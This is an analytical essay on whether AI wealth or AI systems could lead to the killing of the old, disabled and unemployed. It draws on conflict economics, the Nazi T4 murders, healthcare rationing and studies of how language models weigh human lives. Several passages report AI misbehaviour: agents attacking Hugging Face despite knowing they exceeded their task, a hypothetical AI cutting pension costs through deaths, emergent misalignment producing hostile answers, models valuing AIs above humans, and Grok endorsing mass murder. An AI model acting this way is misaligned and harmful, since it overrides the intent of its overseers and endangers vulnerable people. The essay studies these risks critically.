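Esteban and colleagues do not discuss AI. Applying their model to it requires treating the income from AI as a resource rent and the people who control AI as one of the two groups. The second assumption is not far-fetched, since they allow the groups to be divided by class as well as by ethnicity or religion.

In the model, however, a very small elite has less to gain from a massacre than a larger group does. A larger group has more members to benefit from what the victims leave behind, and fewer victims whose taxes it would lose. If one owner in a population of 100 had to give the others 60% of an equal share, with taxes and oil income the same as before, he would have to kill about 98.5% of the population before he was better off, which in practice means everyone else. The plan would be unattractive if neighbours could stop him halfway, because he would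 have gained nothing.

His position changes once he has enough income from machines. If resource income rose from 50 to 5,000 while taxes stayed at 50, he would gain a little from even a single death, because fewer people would have a claim on an enormous income and he would lose almost nothing in taxes. So the model does support one part of Frase's fear. AI could give a tiny elite a financial motive for massacre that no elite dependent on taxpayers has had.

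The elite would also need to win. In the later version of the model, a group's chance of winning depends on how many people it has, so a few hundred owners would almost certainly lose to millions. AI would break this link if machines that don't refuse orders did the fighting. The 2010 version fits that situation better because the chance of winning depends on how much effort each side puts into the fight. A side that puts in 99 units of effort against its opponent's 1 wins 99% of the time, however few people it has.

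The 2010 version also differs from Frase on whether harmless people are safe. In Frase's account, the elite kills the poor because it fears them, so poor people who couldn't revolt would have less to worry about. In the model, deciding not to rebel doesn't protect a group. Those in power still compare the revenue they would keep with and without the group, and may kill its members simply to avoid sharing it with them.

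Frase expects less killing when resources are plentiful, whereas in the model the danger rises with resource income. The predictions differ because the rulers in the model value the billionth unit of income as much as the first. The amount owed to the losers also grows with resource income, because they are entitled to a fraction of it.

Keeping people alive costs much less than giving them an equal share of income. Suppose AI brings in a million units a year in the country with 80 winners and 20 losers. Equal shares for the losers would cost about 200,000 units, which might tempt a ruler to kill them. Pensions of 1 unit each, if that is enough to live on, would cost only 20. If a massacre carried more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of costing the ruler his whole income, he would do better to pay the pensions. The model includes no cost of killing beyond the victims' lost output, an omission that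 matters far more when the gain from killing is 0.002% of the country's income than when it is a fifth.

Abundance therefore helps people who ask to be kept alive more than people who demand an equal say in how the country spends its income. A ruler who found equality too expensive could also refuse it and leave the others poor, as the president of Equatorial Guinea did, without the risks of carrying out a massacre. He would have a financial reason to prefer killing only if something forced him to share but nothing stopped him from killing. A state strong enough to make him share would usually have some power to stop him from killing.

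Where the model does predict killing, the most likely victims are members of a small rival group in an area rich in oil or diamonds, who have a claim on the national income and might one day win power. They may include good farmers, engineers and soldiers, whereas people who fear a cull expect the victims to be those who are no longer needed. Income from AI might put regional minorities, political opponents or a former ruling class in a similar position.

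Esteban and colleagues note that if the two groups differed in productivity, the less productive one would be more likely to become the victim, since killing its members would cost less in lost taxes. Pensioners produce little and have a claim on the budget, but they belong to both groups. The rulers have parents, and so do their soldiers, most of whom expect to grow old. The model assumes that all members of a group want the same thing, so it can explain why one people might destroy another, including its old, but not why the winners would kill their own members.

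## Why the old, the disabled and the unemployed are thought to be at risk

The Nazi government did kill its own people for being of little use. From 1939, doctors in Germany and Austria murdered patients whom officials called "useless eaters", and a patient's ability to work helped to decide whether they lived. People who fear that an AI or its owner would get rid of the unproductive therefore have a precedent. The killers also had an argument, which is older than the Nazis:

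1. A person's life is worth what they contribute to others minus what they cost.
2. Some people, especially the old, the disabled and the unemployed, cost more than they contribute.
3. Therefore other people may get rid of them.

### Where the argument fails

The first step can't explain why contributions are worth anything. A nurse contributes because her work is good for her patients. If a bedridden man's life is worth less than nothing, then so is the work of keeping him alive, and neither his nurse nor the farmer who grows his food is productive. Saying that food is worth growing only for people who produce something in return doesn't solve this, because then everyone works to feed other workers, and the work never benefits anyone for their own sake. Some lives must matter for a reason other than what they produce, and it is hard to think of a reason that would exclude pensioners.

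Whether someone is a net cost also depends on which years you count. Suppose a woman costs other people 10 units a year until she is 20, gives them 15 a year until she is 65, and then costs them 20 a year until she dies at 80. Over her whole life she contributes 175 units more than she costs. But under a rule against anyone who is currently a net cost, she would have been killed as a child. Counting only future costs and contributions would spare the child but condemn the pensioner, even though she gave up part of her earnings for 45 years expecting support in return.

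The second step is true of many pensioners, at least financially. For unemployed and disabled people, it often depends on circumstances. An unemployed bricklayer becomes a net contributor when building picks up, and a wheelchair user who can't work in an office with stairs may be able to work in one with a lift. Advanced AI would also make the second step true of nearly everyone, including surgeons, so the argument would no longer single out the old.

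Defending people by showing that they are useful accepts that their worth depends on usefulness, and it does not protect anyone who will never be useful. The Viennese paediatrician Hans Asperger used this defence under the Nazis when he asked for resources to turn troubled children into useful members of the nation. *Hans Asperger, National Socialism, and “race hygiene” in Nazi-era Vienna* finds no indication that he said so merely as a tactic.

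The third step doesn't follow from the other two. If someone costs more than they contribute, others might not have to spend unlimited amounts on them, but that doesn't give anyone the right to kill them. In the same way, a man's right to refuse his neighbour a loan doesn't allow him to kill the neighbour to stop him asking. Somebody would also have to decide who is unproductive. In a 1941 sermon quoted by History on the Net, the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen warned that everyone would be at the mercy of any committee that could put a person on "the list of unproductives".

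### The tract of 1920

In 1895 Adolf Jost, a philosophy student, called for Germany to legalise euthanasia. His reasons were compassion for the seriously ill and the lack of benefit in their lives, according to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*. He wrote that the value of a life could fall to zero and even become negative.

The lawyer Karl Binding quoted that remark in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920), a tract he wrote with the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche. They asked whether some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. Germany had just lost more than 1.7 million soldiers. Binding asked his readers to imagine a battlefield covered with dead young men, and then an asylum whose inmates received devoted care. He found the contrast shocking and described the inmates as a purposeless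 burden on the state.

Even so, Binding ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live. He would have allowed it only for incurable patients who asked or agreed to die, or who were incapable of deciding. He expected most requests to come from relatives or guardians, and noted that people can disguise hatred as compassion. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton describes a further safeguard in the tract, a panel of two doctors and a lawyer to examine each application. Hoche, whose part of the tract is harsher, claimed some patients were already "mentally dead" and called them "human ballast".

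The tract provoked considerable opposition. It also influenced the Nazi killing programme, which dropped the tract's safeguards but still described patients as a burden.

### Aktion T4 and the Hartheim statistics

In October 1939 Hitler signed a letter on his private notepaper that let chosen doctors grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The programme is now known as Aktion T4, after its head office at Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin. It was illegal even under Nazi law, and some people reported the doctors to the authorities. The cases did not proceed once the justice minister had seen the letter.

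*Schloss Hartheim* (Tapfer, 2016) describes how the organisers chose their victims. They sent forms to the asylums without explaining their purpose. The asylums had to report patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy and senile illness who could do no work or only mechanical work. They also had to report anyone who had been in an institution for five years or more, criminal patients, and patients who weren't German by citizenship or "blood". Three doctors then marked each form with a plus for death or a minus for life. Staff took the condemned patients to one of six killing centres, told them they were going to have a bath, and gassed them with carbon monoxide.

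Many asylums relied on patients' labour in their workshops and fields. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults* reports that patients who could work productively and independently were the most likely to survive. Patients who were bedridden, restless or able to do only simple jobs such as gluing bags were in particular danger. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference. According to Holocaust Centre North, the organisers sent doctors to check when they suspected asylums of listing too many patients as good workers.

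The killing centres later took prisoners from concentration camps as well. In January 1942 the selectors chose about 214 prisoners at the Gross-Rosen camp. JewishGen's *The Killing Centres* recounts that only 125 remained on the list by the time the camp was ready to send them to be gassed. Some of the others had died, and the rest had their deaths postponed because the camp had decided they could work.

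The regime treated healthy unemployed people differently. In 1938 the police arrested more than 10,000 men as "work-shy" and sent them to concentration camps. Many died there, but the regime wanted their labour. It still needed workers, so healthy unemployed people were more useful to it than bedridden people.

In 1945 American soldiers found a register of the killings in a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim Castle in Austria. It lists 35,224 deaths for 1940, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register*. The document, now known as the Hartheim statistics, records a total of 70,273 people "disinfected" by 1 September 1941. Tapfer's figures for the six centres add up to the same total: 18,269 at Hartheim, 13,720 at Sonnenstein, 10,072 at Hadamar, 9,839 at Grafeneck, 9,772 at Brandenburg and 8,601 at Bernburg.

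The compilers also calculated that the murders had saved 885,439,800 Reichsmarks over ten years, including about 142 million for food. The total is exactly what 70,273 people would have cost at 3.50 marks a day for ten years of 360 days, so the compilers assumed that every victim would have lived for another ten years. They subtracted nothing for the work patients had done or for the cost of killing them.

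Even on these assumptions, the saving was less than 90 million marks a year, in an economy that produced well over 100 billion.

The total of 70,273 covers only the first phase. Hitler stopped the transports in August 1941, perhaps because the programme had met its target of about 70,000, or because public opposition was growing. Doctors went on killing patients in ordinary hospitals by starvation and injection. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, estimates that about 200,000 patients had been murdered in Germany and Austria by 1945, and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe.

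### Was saving money the motive?

Viktor Brack, one of the organisers, told the Nuremberg court in 1946 that Hitler wanted to get rid of people who were no longer any use to the Reich, and that their deaths would free doctors, nurses and beds for the army. Brack was on trial for his life and may have thought that an economic motive sounded better than racial hatred. The forms partly support his account because they required a detailed description of each patient's work, but they also included a question about race.

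JewishGen describes Karl Rueff, a decorated First World War veteran with a head wound and occasional seizures. His disability pension paid for his care, yet the programme sent him to the gas chamber at Grafeneck in 1940. This seems to be only partial evidence against a financial motive, because the government would still save money by ending his pension, and his bed was as useful to the army as anyone else's.

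How the organisers chose their victims doesn't establish why they wanted to kill people. A company that dismisses its slowest workers may be cutting jobs because orders have fallen or because the owner dislikes the union. Similarly, T4's doctors could have selected people by their ability to work while the programme's leaders wanted to "cleanse" the German race. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* attributes the killings to the Nazis' view of disabled people as both genetically defective and a financial burden.

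Historians have argued most fiercely over the same question about the murder of the Jews. In a 1991 book, translated as *Architects of Annihilation*, Götz Aly and Susanne Heim claimed that the Holocaust had mainly practical aims. They had found plans by economists and demographers who considered eastern Europe overpopulated and wanted to make it more productive by removing millions of "surplus" people. On this view, the Jews were one "surplus" group among several and were targeted first because they were the easiest to remove.

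Dan Diner, another historian, objected that Aly and Heim had taken the planners' documents at face value. He thought the economic reasons were rationalisations by people who already despised Jews, and that the Nazis never killed anyone for economic reasons alone. Aly replied that the planners had been working on the "Jewish question" and on population policy together since 1938. Housden (1995), in *Population, Economics and Genocide*, tested the two views against the official diaries of Hans Frank, who governed part of occupied Poland.

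In December 1942 Frank's officials expected a food shortage that would leave two million Poles without rations. If the aim had been to shrink the population, the Nazis could have let them starve then. Frank considered several plans for feeding only workers, but adopted none. The war effort needed Polish labour, and in 1943 he decided to raise Polish workers' rations. That autumn, after an escape from one of the camps, the police asked how many of the remaining Jewish prisoners were working. Within weeks they had killed the prisoners in three large camps. Housden concludes that Aly and Heim had found a real plan that covered both Poles and Jews, but that its economic logic can't explain why the Nazis treated the two groups so differently.

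The historian Noakes (2004) comes to a similar view in a review of the English edition. He points out that the Nazis used scarce wartime trains and men to bring Jews to the death camps from all over Europe. When an official in the Baltic asked in 1941 whether to spare Jews who were useful to the economy, his superiors told him that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant". Noakes accepts that the planners helped to make mass murder seem reasonable, but says Aly and Heim don't show that the planners' arguments decided anything. In Aly's later book on the subject, they appear only at the margins.

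The critics have the better case on the Holocaust. The economic motive is harder to dismiss for T4, because work affected who survived. But usefulness protected people only if the Nazis had not already condemned them for another reason. A good worker in an asylum had a fair chance of surviving and a Polish labourer had some chance, while a skilled Jewish worker might gain a few months.

Diner's point is less reassuring about AI than about people. If he is right, human killers needed contempt for their victims before they would kill for a small saving, because contempt removed the concern they would normally have felt. An AI that had never felt such concern wouldn't need contempt to kill for the same reason.

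### Rationing intensive care

When COVID-19 filled Italian hospitals in March 2020, the country's society of intensive-care doctors warned that hospitals might have to set an age limit for admission to intensive care. Some people saw this as a decision to let the old die. It differs from a cull because the doctor isn't trying to kill anyone. If she has two patients and one ventilator, one patient will probably die whatever she does. She will use a second ventilator if it arrives, and she will be glad if the patient she turned away recovers without it. The organisers of T4 wanted their patients to die, so they saw a patient's survival as a failure.

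Outside emergencies, health services often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness or disability counts as less. If a drug gives two people ten more years each, but one has a disability that makes each year count as 0.6, that person gains 6 QALYs and the other gains 10. A 30-year-old also usually has more years to gain than an 80-year-old. Defenders of age criteria say this is fair because the older patient has already had the years that the younger one stands to lose.

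Disability advocates think there is less difference between rationing and culling than this suggests. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, objected that QALYs assign a lower value to the same treatment when a disabled person receives it. The quality-of-life weights often come from surveys of the public, who may imagine disability as worse than disabled people find it. When Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed Americans with serious disabilities, 54% called their quality of life good or excellent.

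The advocates found more examples during the pandemic. In March 2020 NICE, which issues guidance to English hospitals, advised doctors to consider a frailty score when deciding whether to offer intensive care. The score depends partly on how much help someone needs in daily life, so a healthy young man with a learning disability could count as frail. Within days NICE told doctors not to use the score for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

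New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic went further. They applied the same rules to everyone in an acute hospital, including people who already lived on a ventilator. In a severe shortage, a hospital could therefore take a ventilator from someone who had used it for years and give it to a patient with better prospects. Although the doctor would still not intend the first patient's death, he or she would cause it by taking the ventilator away.

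German asylums cut food and nursing before they began killing patients. The Nazis deepened these cuts from 1933, and patients judged unfit for work suffered most, according to Consider the Source NY. The Conversation (2023) cites the murders as an example of "how short the path from exclusion to murder can be". In a passage quoted by JewishGen, the psychiatrist Leo Alexander, who worked for the prosecution at Nuremberg, traced the whole process to the attitude that some sick people were beyond rehabilitation. He said this attitude then spread to the "socially unproductive" and finally to all non-Germans.

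Alexander's account of Nazi killing spreading from the sick to other groups is too neat, because the Nazis were persecuting Jews years before they began T4, their programme of killing disabled people. Rationing doesn't inevitably lead to murder either. Britain has used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for decades to help decide which treatments to fund, and it has not started killing patients. Still, a low QALY score can make further cuts seem reasonable, especially if the people who set the budget never have to justify the shortage.

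### Narita's remarks and *Plan 75*

Nearly three in ten people in Japan are 65 or older. In late 2021 Yusuke Narita, a Japanese economist at Yale, said on an online news programme that the only solution seemed to be mass suicide of the elderly, including "mass seppuku", the ritual disembowelment once practised by samurai. He also discussed making euthanasia compulsory in the future. When a schoolboy asked him to explain, he described a scene in the horror film *Midsommar* in which a cult sends its oldest members off a cliff. He said that whether this was a good thing was a harder question to answer.

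The New York Times brought these remarks to a worldwide audience in February 2023. Narita told the newspaper that critics had taken them out of context and that "mass suicide" was "an abstract metaphor". He said he had mainly meant that old people should give up their leading positions in business and politics to the young. He added that he should have been more careful and had stopped using the phrases the year before.

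His explanation fits some of what he said, since Japanese politicians and executives are often old and slow to retire, but it fits his comments on euthanasia less well. Either way, a retired cleaner has no leading position to give up, so a metaphor about powerful old men would alarm her more than it would alarm them.

Chie Hayakawa's film *Plan 75* (2022) imagines a Japanese government that offers free euthanasia to anyone aged 75 or over, along with a small sum to spend as they like. Michi, a 78-year-old hotel cleaner, signs up after she loses her job and can't find another one or a landlord who will take her. Nobody forces her, which makes the film more troubling than a story about soldiers rounding up pensioners. The state would save money on everyone who accepted, so it would have little reason to make refusing easier.

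Hayakawa was thinking of a 2016 attack in which a former employee of a care home in Sagamihara, near Tokyo, stabbed 19 disabled residents to death. The killer had argued that disabled people were a burden on society.

### An AI that is told only to cut spending

An AI could act on this idea without believing it. Suppose a government lets an AI run its services for pensioners and gives it one instruction, to keep total spending as low as possible. For n pensioners, the total is

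S = c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + cₙTₙ

where c is what a person costs the budget each year and T is how many more years they live. The AI can reduce S by lowering c, perhaps by buying cheaper medicines. It can also do so by lowering T, and nothing in the formula makes that worse.

People have made this calculation without AI. In 2001 the tobacco company Philip Morris circulated a report it had commissioned on smoking in the Czech Republic. The consultants presumably did not want anyone to die, but they counted smokers' early deaths as a benefit to the state budget because the state saved on pensions, health care and housing for the elderly. The company apologised after a public outcry.

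Now suppose the AI is deciding whether to continue a vaccination programme that costs 1 million euros a year and prevents 500 deaths. Each person saved lives for another eight years and receives 20,000 euros a year in pension and care, which comes to 80 million euros for all 500. Keeping the programme therefore adds 81 million euros to spending.

| What the AI counts | Cost of the programme | Value of the 4,000 years of life | Decision |
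|---|---|---|---|
| Spending only | 81 million | 0 | Cancel |
| Spending, and 10,000 per year of life | 81 million | 40 million | Cancel |
| Spending, and 30,000 per year of life | 81 million | 120 million | Keep |

The numbers are invented. In the second row, an AI that cared somewhat about pensioners would still cancel the programme. It would keep the programme only if it valued a year of life at more than 20,250 euros, which is slightly more than the pensioner costs. The more care someone needs, the more the AI would have to value their life to protect it.

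This AI would judge people by what they cost the budget rather than what they produce, so a rich man who had never worked but paid for his own care would be safe. If the AI were instead told to maximise taxes minus spending, productivity would matter again. That instruction would turn the first step of the argument for culling into the AI's goal, although the finance ministry might see it only as a sensible target.

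The instruction would lead to deaths only if several ordinary safeguards were missing. The AI would have to lack both a goal of its own that gave pensioners' lives enough weight and a rule against saving money through deaths. It would also have to proceed without asking what the ministry wanted, while nobody with the power to stop it was watching the death rate. If it already handled care and benefit decisions, it could cause deaths by approving less, without attacking anyone.

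An AI could understand the purpose of an instruction without caring about it, because understanding is a capability and doesn't determine the AI's goals. A clever AI would surely understand that the ministry wanted less waste, not more deaths. Present chatbots usually understand such things, and if asked how to reduce pension spending, one would be far more likely to suggest a later retirement age than cancelling vaccinations. But a tax lawyer may know exactly what parliament meant a law to achieve and still search it for loopholes, because her client pays her to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that they were acting outside their task, and most of them carried on.

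Training could produce an AI like the tax lawyer. If its developers reward it whenever monthly spending falls, they reinforce whatever it did to cut spending, whether or not it knew that they would object. An AI that noticed that a cut would cause deaths and held back would score worse than one that noticed and went ahead. Developers could prevent this by also penalising deaths, but they would have to decide how heavily. If they left out the penalty, any protection for pensioners would have to come from the value the AI had already learnt to place on old people's lives, which researchers have begun to measure.

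## Do present AI systems value some lives less than others?

Researchers have to infer the value a language model places on people's lives from its choices, because its developers never wrote one down. They repeatedly ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, then use its answers to calculate an exchange rate between lives, meaning how many lives of one group the model treats as equal to one life of another.

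### How to calculate an exchange rate

The best-known version of this method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave a model two options, such as saving 10 lives in the United States and 10 lives in Nigeria, and asked which outcome it would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the options to see whether the order mattered.

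They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each utility as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. Suppose a model chooses 10 people from country A over 10 people from country B in 84% of its answers. If the bottom half of the fraction equals 1, country A's utility is higher by 1.

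To compare different numbers of people, they fitted a curve for each group:

U = a · ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b are constants. The logarithm means each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility. If that amount is 1 in both countries, the utilities might be as follows.

| People saved | Utility in country A | Utility in country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
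| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 |

A model that assigns the same utility to saving one person from country A as to saving 10 from country B has an exchange rate of 10 to 1. It would still choose to save 100 people from country B over one from country A in 84% of its answers.

The rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. If every tenfold increase added 2 instead of 1, the same 84% preference would give a rate of about 3 to 1. So a model whose choices hardly depend on whether it saves 10 people or 100 can have a very large exchange rate even if its preference between the countries is modest.

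### GPT-4o's exchange rates

The most striking results came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth about 10 Christian lives. It also ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

These values are uneven, but people who fear a cull would expect a different ranking. The average American produces far more than the average Pakistani, so a model that valued people for their output would have put Americans first. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models get their values from their training text, since large models train on much of the same text and end up with similar preferences.

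GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Preferring machines to people would be more dangerous than preferring one country to another, because it could disadvantage everyone.

The answers were too consistent to be random. A model that prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z, and the largest models broke this rule less than 1% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similar consistency in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They had the models choose between saving lives of different nationalities, religions and animal species, and between policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted, on average, 94% of the rest.

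Even a consistent ranking can be a product of the test. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs designed for AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare.

### When "no preference" is an option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed that option and left four answers that each favoured one side, its answers again produced an unequal ranking.

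Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that a model might deny favouring one country's people if asked outright, even though its choices implied that it did. Similarly, a manager may sincerely say that age doesn't matter to him and still keep hiring the younger candidate. But the manager has to hire someone anyway, whereas GPT-4o ranked the countries only because the researchers gave it no other option.

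Khan and colleagues' experiment shows that GPT-4o avoids ranking lives by nationality when it can. But they acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the experiment doesn't show that the original calculation was wrong.

How much this reassures us depends on the decision. An AI running a pension office could choose the equivalent of "No preference" by applying the same rules to everyone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to choose between them or draw lots. The forced choice is an artificial test of how a model would treat people in general, but it resembles an emergency quite closely.

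The order of the options also affected the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their test, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000.

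"Utility Engineering" averages the answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent. Averaging gives better predictions of the model's other choices, which the paper presents as strong evidence that always choosing "A" expresses indifference. But averaging would improve the predictions even if the model simply had a habit of choosing "A", because it cancels out the habit. Either way, a preference for a letter can't explain GPT-4o's ranking of countries, since it doesn't favour any country once the answers are averaged over both orders.

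The question may also fail to measure whose lives a model values more, because asking which state of the world it prefers is different from asking whom it would let die. Someone might be especially pleased to hear that ten people had survived a terminal illness in a country with poor hospitals, without thinking that their lives were worth more. The researchers said in an online discussion that they had tried to rule this out by specifying that the people would otherwise die. A critic who examined their published code concluded that the figures in the paper came from a version of the question without those words. The critic also found that rewording the question made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions much weaker.

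Mazeika has said that exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. This is encouraging, because an AI that had to make real decisions about people's lives would probably reason about them first. But in some tests, models have still valued lives unequally after reasoning.

### The same choice in a school essay

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between two outcomes and let them reason for up to a few hundred words first. They posed the choice either as a plain question or as a decision for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes involved either preventing one death or adding one year of life in one of seven world regions.

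The rankings of all 50 outcomes were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For outcomes about human lives, the average was 0.88, the lowest of the six subjects tested.

Even 0.88 may overstate how stable the rankings are. Suppose a model always ranked preventing a death above adding a year of life, but put the regions in a random order each time. The correlation would still average about 0.75, because the seven deaths would always come before the seven years of life. The two Llama models and Qwen averaged between 0.80 and 0.85, so their ranking of the regions probably depended a good deal on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.98, so its ranking of human lives hardly changed.

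Claude was much less consistent when it compared human lives with other things. In a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings, so a test that used only a news article would have missed this.

The exchange rates also changed. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing one utility by another, without fitting a curve, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 10 to 1. But the variation suggests that a model has no single exchange rate.

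The original researchers had checked whether GPT-4o's preferences were stable by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and putting the questions among unrelated software logs. The utilities hardly changed. This doesn't contradict the later results, because none of those changes gave the model a different reason for answering. A person might give the same opinion in French and English, but different opinions in a school essay and an argument on Reddit.

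A model that gives people's lives equal weight in a laboratory test may not do so in a hospital or a benefits office, and an alarming ranking in a test may not appear anywhere else.

### What models think an hour is worth

Models also put different prices on people's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept money to have an appointment delayed by 60 minutes. The study changed only the user's country, covering 193 countries, and raised the offer from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. It then estimated the sum at which each model's answer changed from no to yes.

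| Continent | Average compensation for an hour |
|---|---|
| Europe | $12.20 |
| North America | $9.30 |
| Oceania | $9.20 |
| Asia | $8.80 |
| South America | $8.70 |
| Africa | $7.50 |

The averages combine models that gave very different answers. GLM-5.2 would accept an average of $1.10 for an African user and $6.30 for a European, while Mistral Large 3 gave $16.50 and $18.50. Mistral's averages are high partly because it set the price at $25 for every country in one of the three versions of the question.

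For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation in the price of an hour. These models seem to price time by what the person could have earned, roughly as an economist might. He and colleagues take no position on whether this is fair. A flat rate would treat everyone's hour as equal, but $10 is worth much more to someone in a poor country.

A model that puts a lower price on some people's time doesn't necessarily value their lives less. A court might award a banker more than a cleaner for a lost day's work, but it would still punish the killing of either as murder. The two kinds of test also gave opposite results. GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives above American ones, while the models in this study priced an hour lower in Asia than in North America. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that we can't infer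 how a model values people's lives from how it values their time.

The result could still matter to people without jobs. If a model valued an hour of someone's time by the earnings they would lose, it might treat an unemployed person's time as worth almost nothing and make them wait the longest. The study by He and colleagues didn't test this, because it gave the models no information about the users except their country.

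### Scientists, children and the elderly

None of these experiments compares pensioners with workers or disabled people with healthy ones. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) came closer. It gave models moral dilemmas, with at least five wordings of each type, and pressed them for a direct answer.

DeepSeek often chose to save one scientist and let two strangers die, with the explanation that this was "justified by the greater benefit to society". The strangers could have been surgeons, since the question included no details about them. This reasoning is closer to the rationale for a cull than GPT-4o's ranking of countries is, because it gives more weight to the lives of people judged more useful. DeepSeek also sometimes chose to save priceless artefacts instead of people.

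When Gemini had to give the last seat in an escape rocket to either a child or an elderly person, it first chose the child, who had longer to live. After repeated questioning, it argued that the old person's wisdom could help the group and ended up contradicting itself. The GPT models discussed a similar choice between a medical researcher and several strangers at length but avoided deciding. In role play, they sometimes saved the researcher.

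These were small tests of models that are now old, and the results are no more precise than "often". The dilemmas were about whom to rescue, as in the rationing of intensive care, so Gemini's preference for the child doesn't imply that it would kill an old person who wasn't competing with anyone for rescue.

Medical tests are more realistic. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient. The models were more likely to recommend scans such as CT and MRI for patients with high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests, or none, for patients with lower incomes. But poverty did not always lead to less care, since the models also sent homeless patients to urgent care more often.

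A model could cause harm in this way without ranking anyone's life. If it skipped a scan that would have found a tumour, the patient might die even though the model had never compared her life with a richer patient's. Measuring exchange rates between lives wouldn't detect this kind of bias.

### Do models act on their preferences?

An uneven ranking is more worrying if it affects what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility, which shows that their preferences carry over to questions without a fixed choice of answers. But the models were still only answering questions, and they had nothing to lose by naming a painting.

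Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences between outcomes affected the quality of their work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as part of a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome was either one the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people of a nationality it favoured, or one it had ranked low. A panel of other AI models then judged which work was better, without being told which version it came from.

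The models did not work harder for the outcomes they preferred, though they should have if they had cared about them. Across 8,400 pairs, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The judges could recognise better work, since work produced under a prompt urging greater effort won 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor, apparently because they held back, or perhaps because the harmful subject distracted them.

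This is good evidence that the models weren't quietly working for the groups they ranked highest. It is weaker evidence about how they choose between groups. A model might not try harder on an essay when doing so would save people it favours, yet still favour them when asked to distribute medicine. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks.

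So an uneven ranking could affect people when someone asks a model to choose between them. That would be unjust, and in a hospital it could be lethal. But a model would try to cause the deaths of people it ranks low only if it treated its ranking as a goal, and the competition experiment found no sign of that.

### Hostile answers and a staged death

Models have sometimes expressed much worse views than these rankings imply. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training had changed the model's behaviour far more widely than they intended. The hostility did not appear when the users in the training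 examples asked for flawed code for a security lesson.

This shows that developers could make a model hostile to people by accident. But the model was hostile to humans in general, and the researchers mostly measured what it said. A model's statement that people deserve to die, like Gemini's message to the student in Michigan, is weak evidence that the model would act to kill them.

In late 2025 news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had said it would destroy the world's Jewish population rather than Musk's brain. A user had made it choose between the two, and Grok justified its choice by what Musk might do for humanity. Grok was also giving Musk absurd praise in other answers around that time, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts. The answer seems to reflect an exaggerated view of Musk more than a judgement about Jews. It is still alarming, because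 the chatbot justified mass murder by one man's supposed usefulness. But we can't tell from a single reply to a strange question how often Grok would have answered this way.

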